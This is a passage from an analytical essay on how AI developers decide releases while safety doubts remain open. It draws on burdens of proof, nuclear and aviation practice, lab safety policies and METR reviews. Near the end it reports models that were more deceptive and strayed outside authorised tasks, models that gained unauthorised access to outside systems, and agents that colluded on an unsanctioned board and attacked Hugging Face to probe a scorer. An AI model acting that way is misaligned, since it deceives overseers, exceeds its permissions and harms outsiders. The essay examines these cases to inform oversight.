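| Named authority accepts what remains | Fewer doubts are small enough to accept | Many small doubts may together exceed the threshold |
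| At least 95% confidence | No change, unless the developer raises the threshold | Matters only as far as the doubts lower confidence |
| Expected harm below expected benefit | The permitted probability falls | Matters only as far as the doubts raise the probability of harm |
| Danger present unless ruled out | No change once the danger is under consideration | One danger that nobody has ruled out is enough |
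| Release in stages | The first stage must be smaller or better protected | Depends on the rule for adding users |

If the harm were 500 times the benefit, the expected-value limit would fall to 0.2% and M would have failed before the report. If the harm were ten times the benefit, the limit would be 10% and M would pass even after the weak report. The 95% rule gives the same answers in both cases. Under the strictest rule, sixteen trivial doubts would be sixteen more reasons to block M, but they would hardly change the expected value.

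A board also has to consider more than one danger. Suppose M posed five unrelated dangers, each with a 1.2% chance of causing harm 50 times the benefit of release. Each would pass the expected-value rule alone, but the total expected harm would be three times the benefit. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers usually assess risks one at a time and leave unclear how to judge the total. We can add the harms in this example only because they are all on the same scale. It is hard to put harms such as cyberattacks and violations of privacy on one scale.

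### Who loses when the evidence is balanced

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence leaves them in doubt. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens that help to explain how they do it:

- The **burden of production** determines who must offer some evidence before the court will consider an issue.
- The **burden of persuasion** determines who loses if the court is still unconvinced at the end.
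- The **tactical burden** falls on whoever would probably lose if nobody offered more evidence. It can move back and forth during a trial, while the law fixes the other two.

In one of their examples, a man proves that a woman accepted his offer of a contract, and she replies that she was insane at the time. In a civil case like this, she generally has to produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court that she was more likely than not insane, so he wins if the evidence is balanced. In a murder case, by contrast, the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution then has to prove that it was not self-defence, so the accused goes free if the evidence is balanced.

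The customer would lose under the civil arrangement, because they would have to show that M is more likely than not to be capable, and the strong report brings the probability only to 43%. Leg A would therefore stand. Under the criminal arrangement, the customer would only have to produce credible evidence, and the developer would then have to disprove it, which it plainly has not done with the probability at 43%. The criminal arrangement, with the developer in the prosecution's position, fits better because a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

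The burden of production could also keep vague doubts from blocking a release. Under Assurance 2.0, a doubt blocks a claim even if no one has offered evidence for the doubt. A reviewer who first required a small amount of evidence could dismiss the suggestion that memory errors had corrupted a test report, while the customer's session log would easily meet the requirement. The requirement has to be low because the developer controls most of the evidence, and an outsider who suspects poor elicitation may be unable to show it without access to the tests.

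The standard of proof determines how convincing the winning side has to be. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, define four standards. An audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1. The model then compares the strongest argument on each side, ignoring any whose premises the audience does not accept:

| Standard | What the side with the burden needs |
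|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one usable argument |
| Preponderance of evidence | Its strongest argument outweighs the strongest one against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, its strongest argument exceeds a set weight and leads by a set margin |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, the strongest argument against it is below a set weight |

Suppose a board gives the argument for M's safety a weight of 0.8 and the argument from the customer's report a weight of 0.5. The developer meets the preponderance standard. If clear and convincing evidence requires a weight above 0.7 and a lead above 0.4, the developer fails that standard because its lead is only 0.3. Better evidence for safety might raise the 0.8 to 0.95, which would be enough. But if proof beyond reasonable doubt requires the opposing argument to weigh less than 0.2, the developer can't meet that standard just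 by adding support for safety and also has to answer the report.

This model counts only the strongest doubt, so it handles a serious defeater well and prevents trivial doubts from defeating a case by their number. It works poorly when many small doubts add up to a large one. Gordon and Walton do not add the weights together because arguments may not be independent. They also reject attempts to turn the standards of proof into probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance of the evidence.

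Their objection is reasonable for courts, which rarely have reliable numbers. But a developer still needs a reason to choose one standard over another, and the expected-value rule provides one. If wrongly releasing M would do 50 times as much harm as a safe release would do good, the developer should be about 98% sure that no harm will follow before releasing it. Even if the numbers are too uncertain to use directly, a ratio that large is still a good reason to set the standard far above preponderance.

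### Open items in nuclear design assessment

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a formal way to proceed while problems remain unresolved. Its Generic Design Assessment examines a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site. The process is still in use. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that the government directed regulators to start assessing another reactor design in September 2026.

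Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), a full assessment can end in acceptance, interim acceptance with a list of issues to resolve, or refusal because of a significant and unacceptable shortfall. ONR expects interim acceptance to be an exception.

The Westinghouse AP1000 reactor received interim acceptance in 2011 with 51 open issues. According to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017), Westinghouse had to resolve all of them before construction could begin. It paused the process, resumed in 2014 and submitted about 600 more documents. For each issue, the inspector who had assessed the work had to defend to a panel the decision to close it. The panel decided to accept the design, a programme board ratified the decision, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector confirmed it in March 2017. Construction still needed a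 site licence and a separate consent.

ONR's acceptance left some questions open. Over the whole assessment, ONR recorded 708 "assessment findings", which the operator of a future plant would have to resolve, and 27 minor shortfalls that needed no specific action. ONR generally leaves a matter for later only if the existing case is sufficient and the further evidence depends on something not yet available, such as information about the site, the operator's choices about design or staffing, a later stage of construction, or details from a manufacturer.

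The doubt about M's elicitation would not qualify, because the existing case is not sufficient without an answer and the developer could run better tests now. The doubt is more like one of the 51 issues than one of the 708 findings. A question about how customers use M would be a better candidate to leave for later, as long as the case for releasing M did not depend on the answer.

Exposure also differs greatly. Nobody lived near an operating British AP1000 while the 51 issues were open, because nobody could build one, but customers are already using M. Nuclear practice therefore supports continuing a review while serious issues are open, but not continuing to operate the system.

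ONR had more difficulty setting deadlines. For an earlier reactor, the UK EPR, it set 17 points in construction by which operators had to resolve particular findings. These did not match the operators' own schedule, which had four points. ONR then let operators propose the timing in the construction schedule they agree with ONR. That flexibility is safe for a reactor because ONR can still withhold consent for construction. A developer that sets its own deadlines for a model already on sale faces no such check.

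British law also requires nuclear operators not only to meet a fixed limit but to keep reducing risk until the time, trouble and money needed for any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Under this principle, the 1.2% risk before the report would not have been enough to justify releasing M. The developer would also have had to consider whether to pay for a second testing team with its own elicitation methods, which was probably worth the expense for a harm this large.

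### Aircraft that fly with broken equipment

Aviation is a closer comparison, because airlines carry passengers on aircraft with known faults. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order during a flight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed such lists after finding that an aircraft could remain as safe as its certificate requires with some items not working. The lists are meant for flying a short period until the items are repaired, and an airline needs formal FAA authorisation to use one.

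An item qualifies for the list if the remaining equipment provides an acceptable level of safety, sometimes with restrictions on the flight. AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists* gives the example of an aircraft with a broken pressurisation system, which may still fly if it stays at or below 10,000 feet or carries extra oxygen for the people on board. AeroCorner's *The MEL* explains that if a broken item is not on the list, the airline has to repair it before departure.

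Each listed item belongs to one of four categories, which determine how long the repair can wait. Bentley (2017), writing for an aviation training company, gives the limit for category B as three calendar days, not counting the day of discovery. Staff must also log the fault, deactivate the item and mark it with a notice. NATA (2024), a US aviation trade association, stresses that even when a fault is listed, the operator still has to judge whether the aircraft as a whole is safe to fly.

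The most useful feature for AI developers is that, before anything breaks and with no passengers at the gate, people decide which problems can wait. Nobody decided in advance whether a report like the customer's could wait. The report would fail the main test anyway, because the remaining protection, leg B, relies on the same elicitation that is now in doubt, like a backup instrument that shares a power supply with the one that failed.

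The developer could still write a similar list for M's safeguards. If one of two independent monitoring systems failed, the list might allow three days for repairs, provided that every customer still had the full safeguards. The method is less suitable for doubts about M's abilities. A broken pressurisation system is a known fault with known consequences, but the developer does not yet know whether M has a dangerous ability or what else the testers missed.

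### Greenblatt's argument about high-assurance cases

AI companies may be unable to satisfy even a rule that allows some residual doubt. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that they were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. By high assurance, he meant roughly a 0.25% chance that a company's AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies would meet this standard below 20% if such AI arrived within four years.

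One obstacle is that a company would probably have to protect its models from the most capable state hackers. Another is ruling out scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence would look favourable, and that even then he might see a 3% chance that the AI was scheming. Other safeguards would have to reduce that risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. He gave a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction while staying competitive.

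Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without the missing evidence. A pause long enough to produce it might last many years, and a company that paused that long would lose its place at the frontier. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop if they put the risk above 50%. In many circumstances he would not want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its own AI to reduce the risks that less careful companies create.

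These two arguments have different implications for the choice of rule. The first, that companies cannot show the risk to be low enough, mostly counts against deployment. If a company has tried hard to show that its system is safe and still estimates a 3% chance of scheming, a demanding rule should block the system. A more lenient rule would allow the release without making the system safer.

Part of the first argument does count against the strictest rule. Greenblatt points out that a system may well be safe even if nobody can demonstrate it, so a rule that demands proof will block some safe systems. But that does not justify releasing every system the rule would block. For a harm 50 times as large as the benefit, the expected-value rule allows a risk of about 2%. Even an 80% chance that everything was fine would leave a 20% risk, ten times that limit, and the harm from an existential catastrophe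 would be far more than 50 times the benefit.

The second argument is a stronger objection to any company adopting such a rule alone. The rules as applied to M assume that blocking a release prevents the harm. If competitors release equally dangerous systems anyway, blocking prevents less harm, and a careful company also loses the chance to help. But every company can consider itself the careful one, and Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. The argument therefore supports imposing a rule on all companies at once, through regulation or agreement. He left that possibility out of most of his analysis because he thought it unlikely to happen soon.

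Ziosi and colleagues raise a different concern, that safety cases may be unsuitable for a technology that changes this fast. The method comes from mature engineering and loses value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A case that leaves out an unknown danger may give false reassurance. This is a reason to be more careful about relying on a finished safety case, but it does not make it safer to release a system whose case is unfinished.

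M's developer is in a much easier position than the companies Greenblatt describes. Its safety case concerns one known cyber task, and it can keep using M for internal defensive work while it reads the session log and retests the safeguards. A halt of a few weeks would cost it some sales but not require it to give up its place at the frontier.

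## How AI developers have decided with doubts open

M's developer can wait a few weeks. The largest AI companies face stronger commercial pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for deciding what to do about dangerous models. How an open doubt affects a decision under each policy depends on how the company worded its thresholds and who applies them.

### What the policies require

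Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, hear about the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

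The policy's standard of proof is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow, which puts the burden on the developer. But this standard belongs to a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then has to make the strong argument first.
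- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the strong argument, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs.

In any other situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop because of an open doubt if competitors are close behind and nobody knows how careful they are. Anthropic's reason resembles Greenblatt's second argument, that a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace.

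OpenAI's policy is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership makes the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks". A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

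Google DeepMind built its policy around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The February 2025 version allowed general release only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate for each level the model had reached. In its summary of the current version, 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind promises to reduce severe risks "when such capability levels are attained", and to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". Read literally, the first phrase covers a model that has reached a dangerous level but not one that might have. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but calls its governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

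After the strong report, there is a 43% chance that M can do the dangerous task. A developer that acts only on capabilities it has established ("has reached") could carry on, but one that acts on capabilities it cannot rule out ("might have reached") would have to strengthen its safeguards.

### Dangers that nobody could rule out

Anthropic applied the stricter wording to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model under ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, so an inconclusive result was enough to require them.

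Anthropic released Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had crossed its ASL-3 threshold, which was the ability to substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The gain was large, but the trial was small and the result was well below the fivefold gain that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic released the model with classifiers to block dangerous requests about weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model.

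OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI's threshold for High capability was that a system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it treated the system as High and released it with the safeguards that this level requires.

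In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a higher level. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments.

In all three cases, the company left the defeater open and acted as if it were true. This is the precautionary rule. It restricts the developer less than a halt does, and Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both still went on sale.

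The rule makes the argument depend entirely on the safeguards, however, so M's would need retesting first. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary, Anthropic disclosed that its own safeguards had been weaker than it thought. It had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk upward. A developer that relies on safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous should need better evidence for them than it did when it believed the model was harmless.

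### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of adding safeguards. Reuters reported that the model, planned for release in October, had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

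Most of the evidence in the model's favour is not public. OpenAI had planned the release, so it presumably had such evidence, but outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The rule OpenAI used to decide is also unclear. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds cover what a model can do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so OpenAI probably applied a separate standard for behaviour.

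There is good reason to treat such a finding more strictly than the doubts about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, because testers had seen GPT-6.1 Astra misbehave, whereas the earlier doubts were about abilities that nobody had established. Safeguards are also less effective against deception. A filter for questions about weapons works the same way whether or not the model is honest, but many other safeguards rely on reading the model's reasoning or trusting its account of what it did. Evidence that a model deceives people undermines those safeguards as well as the claim that the model is trustworthy.

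### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

Anthropic's decision of November 2026 was about the pace of AI progress. One of its thresholds is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which could bring every other danger forward. The policy has two conditions for it:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.
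- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to AI automating the research, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Both conditions are precautionary, since the first requires only an expectation and the second does not require proof of the cause. But Anthropic changed its definition of this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision made clear that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A reasonable argument for this is that such a trend might continue. Still, a company that revises a threshold while approaching it should expect outsiders to examine the new wording closely.

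In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, the evaluation organisation, but did not take part in METR's investigation of Anthropic and was giving a personal opinion. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

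The measurements help to explain why it relied on expectation. METR had just published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an eleven-week investigation. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the estimate depends on the method:

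| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence that is not public | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

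These figures cannot establish whether Anthropic was above or below exactly 2. The comparison period is also disputable. The later increase would look too large if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, and too small if AI was already speeding up research by then, since that would raise the baseline. METR was more confident about the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

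By relying on expectation, Anthropic could act without waiting for a measurement that might never settle the question. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a trend, because the trend will already have had its effects by the time the evidence is conclusive. It did not resolve the disagreement over whether earlier models had already crossed the threshold without Anthropic saying so.

Meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, and the policy pairs it with plans for better security and closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, but it did not in itself stop anything. Anthropic went further on November 30. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.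 Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also revealed a delay in training. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

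In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026), which had been checking Anthropic's reasoning for most of the year, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

Much of that evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

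The later evidence could show that Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but it could not fix the argument Anthropic had used when it decided. A developer that gets the right answer from a weak survey may get the wrong one next time if it uses the same method. The overlooked possibility, acceleration, also turned out to be the important one, since by November the dispute was about that rather than full automation.

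In its August report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, though by then its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

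The public wording, "not yet," was consistent with the estimate of 1.97. But a reader would take it to mean that Anthropic had checked and found itself below the threshold, because the wording left out that the estimate was very close to the threshold and had a wide margin of error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

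Those two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement still mattered for oversight, because Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers models that Anthropic itself has concluded are over the threshold. The company therefore decides whether one of the conditions for reviewing its own decision is met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

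The terms of METR's access varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. When METR investigated acceleration, it saw internal benchmark scores and training data and interviewed staff, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

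This explanation is partly convincing, because a recipe for faster AI research would increase the danger if it spread. It is also commercially convenient, and METR did not endorse it. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Because of the redactions, METR's argument rests on its authority rather than on evidence readers can check. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders who doubt the figure of 2 can challenge the benchmark analysis, but they cannot check the evidence that carried most weight for mistakes, even though METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential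 RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. If so, the public evidence is more reassuring than the hidden evidence. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than another reading of the published version.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, objects to the whole approach. It examines five companies' policies from 2023 to 2025, including earlier versions of the three above. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, but the views are its writers' own.

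One of Collman and colleagues' complaints is that the companies treat what they have measured as fact. To show this, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. They also change Google DeepMind's wording about models reaching a capability level to models "assessed as" reaching it. The same correction would change leg A from "M cannot carry out the task" to "we believe, from 300 failed attempts, that M cannot carry out the task". Collman and colleagues find that none of the policies adequately allows for a test that misses a real danger.

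Collman and colleagues also object that the companies list the risks they can foresee without estimating the total. Anthropic had promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat with substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood danger needs a larger allowance for uncertainty. They want companies to publish a probability of catastrophe for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of, and the level of risk they would accept. They also criticise Anthropic for dropping an earlier commitment to plan its finances for a pause.

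The decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent count partly against the first complaint. In both cases the company acted on a danger it had not demonstrated, and Collman and colleagues themselves credit Anthropic with recognising that it could not fully trust its tests. But those doubts arose because the test results were borderline. The complaint is about tests that wrongly indicate no danger, as M's 300 attempts may have done, and a rule for borderline results does not address those.

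Anthropic has since answered some of the objections, though not by name. Its current policy requires it to assess the overall risk, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and admit when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. The report also has a separate argument about forms of misalignment that nobody has detected. However, Anthropic still grades the risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and the policy sets no numerical limit on the total risk.

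Developers can also list a limitation without taking it into account. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in the August report and then "doesn't alter its conclusions". The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case found the same fault in that case.

Collman and colleagues' demand for a numerical estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has imagined is harder to defend. They accept that the estimate may be a guess, but experts would have almost nothing to base it on, and a precise-looking total could create the confidence that Collman and colleagues object to. Their request for a stated limit is much easier to meet. A company can decide what level of risk it would refuse to accept without knowing the current level, and if it publishes that limit before the next disputed test result, outsiders can see whether the company changes it.

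## Updating the safety case when field reports arrive

M's developer wrote its safety case from what it knew before the release. New versions of M or new tools can later make a claim in the case false, and reports like the customer's can show that a claim is false. Feakins and colleagues call continued evaluation after release one of the most basic principles of safety engineering. They cite a 2008 complaint about "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit unused once the system is in service.

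### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers of automated vehicles to use safety performance indicators to detect when a claim in the safety case stops being true. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and a named claim. If the measurements cross the threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated.

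Suppose a car's safety case claims that its driving software rarely needs the emergency fail-safe. The metric could be unexpected fail-safe activations per 10,000 miles, with a maximum of two. If the fleet averages three, the claim has failed, even if nobody has crashed. But two or fewer would not prove the claim, because a metric captures only some of the ways a claim can be false.

Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as fail-safe activations, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing predictions based on the leading indicators with what the lagging ones later recorded, and recalibrating the leading indicators.

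After a breach, engineers look for the root cause, update the safety case and, if necessary, restrict the vehicles. They might lower the maximum speed, exclude some areas or ground the whole fleet. How quickly they must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that this scheme rests on an argument of its own, which can also fail. They propose extra monitors to look for signs of failure:

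- A loss occurs although no lower-level indicator gave a warning.
- An indicator is breached again before engineers have analysed the previous breach, so they are falling behind.
- Engineers cannot find the cause of a breach.
- Breaches continue after the fix.

They have not yet validated these monitors in practice. M's developer could still borrow the basic method, with thresholds like these:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Threshold |
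|---|---|---|
| Credible reports that M completed the task for a user | Leg A | One |
| Working attacks that M wrote and the safeguards blocked | Leg A | One |
| Share of test attacks that get past the safeguards each week | Leg B | 1 in 1,000 |
| New elicitation methods that greatly improve similar models | The elicitation brought out M's full ability | One |

The last indicator adapts a suggestion from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) that evaluators watch public leaderboards for better ways to elicit a model's abilities. Finding a better method there could reopen the doubt about elicitation even if no customer reports anything.

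A breach is less certain for M than for a car, because a car records its own fail-safe activations, whereas a customer's report may be mistaken. A breach of the first indicator should therefore open a defeater and make leg A unsupported rather than false. The developer could avoid false alarms by counting only confirmed successes, but then leg A would still count as supported throughout the investigation.

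### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

Ratiu and colleagues credit the term "dynamic safety case" to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli. The idea is to manage safety throughout a system's life, using evidence from its operation. Ratiu and colleagues object that the early research did not explain how to choose monitors or link a breach to the safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to update safety cases for AI. Each piece of evidence carries a timestamp and a link to earlier versions of the system. After an update, the developer repeats the tests and argues that the new version is as safe as the old one. This saves work, but small increases in risk can add up. If each update could raise the risk by 5% without anyone noticing, ten updates could raise it by 63%. The developer should therefore also compare each version with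 the one the board originally approved.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a case in use should also define the model version, deployment context and capability levels outside which it no longer holds, and name the events that force a reassessment, such as an update or new intelligence about threats. Clear boundaries would have helped with M. If the case had covered M only with a listed set of tools, a customer who attached another tool would have been outside those boundaries from the start, whether or not M succeeded.

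Some relevant changes happen outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the steps of an attack that do not involve AI may become easier. This could increase the risk M poses.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The assessment recommends more detail on how often this would happen and a commitment to systematic, continuous monitoring. The statement does not identify any event that would require Google DeepMind to reopen a case.

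### A seven-day timetable

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is more specific about what should happen after release. To support the claim that there is no risk of novel attacks, it relies on three procedures: monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence to this claim without an argument connecting the two.

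Barrett and colleagues filled in some of the missing argument and added the hypothetical deadlines from their confidence calculation: one day to detect a new type of attack, five to revise the case and one to take the model offline. They sketch an argument linking the seven-day total to a limit on harm: no past attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, so an AI-enabled one would not do so in seven days either. Even if the history is right, this inference is weak, because past attackers did not have this AI and the historical losses are counted from detection, by which time an attack may have been doing damage for weeks.

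Attackers try to avoid notice, and Barrett and colleagues think it quite likely that doubts about detecting attacks within one day would be sustained. They suggest combining sources, such as criminal chat groups and intelligence shared between companies' security centres. This helps only if each source catches attacks that the others miss.

Detection can be slow even when a developer holds all the records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found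 nothing else as serious.

METR wants investigators of a serious incident to establish which models and safeguards were involved, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address that cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Five days is therefore enough to revise the safety case only if the revision doesn't have to answer all of these questions. The developer can mark a claim as unsupported on the first day and use the other four to work out what else depends on it. Requiring the developer to restore the claim within five days would encourage weak answers.

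Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that nobody can effectively recall an open model once others have copied it.

Another problem is that Barrett and colleagues start the shutdown clock when the top claim becomes false. In the earlier example, M's top claim became unsupported but not false, so its developer could meet every deadline without ever taking M offline. The clock should start when the claim becomes unsupported, and the developer should at least restrict access at that point.

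### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In two July 2026 incidents that began as cyber evaluations, models acted against real outsiders. The incidents tested assumptions that developers and evaluators had been relying on, although they are not reports from ordinary customers.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cyber benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been set impossible tasks by mistake. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical.

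The incident directly contradicted OpenAI's assumption that the agents were isolated from one another. It also weakens two assumptions that many safety cases share:

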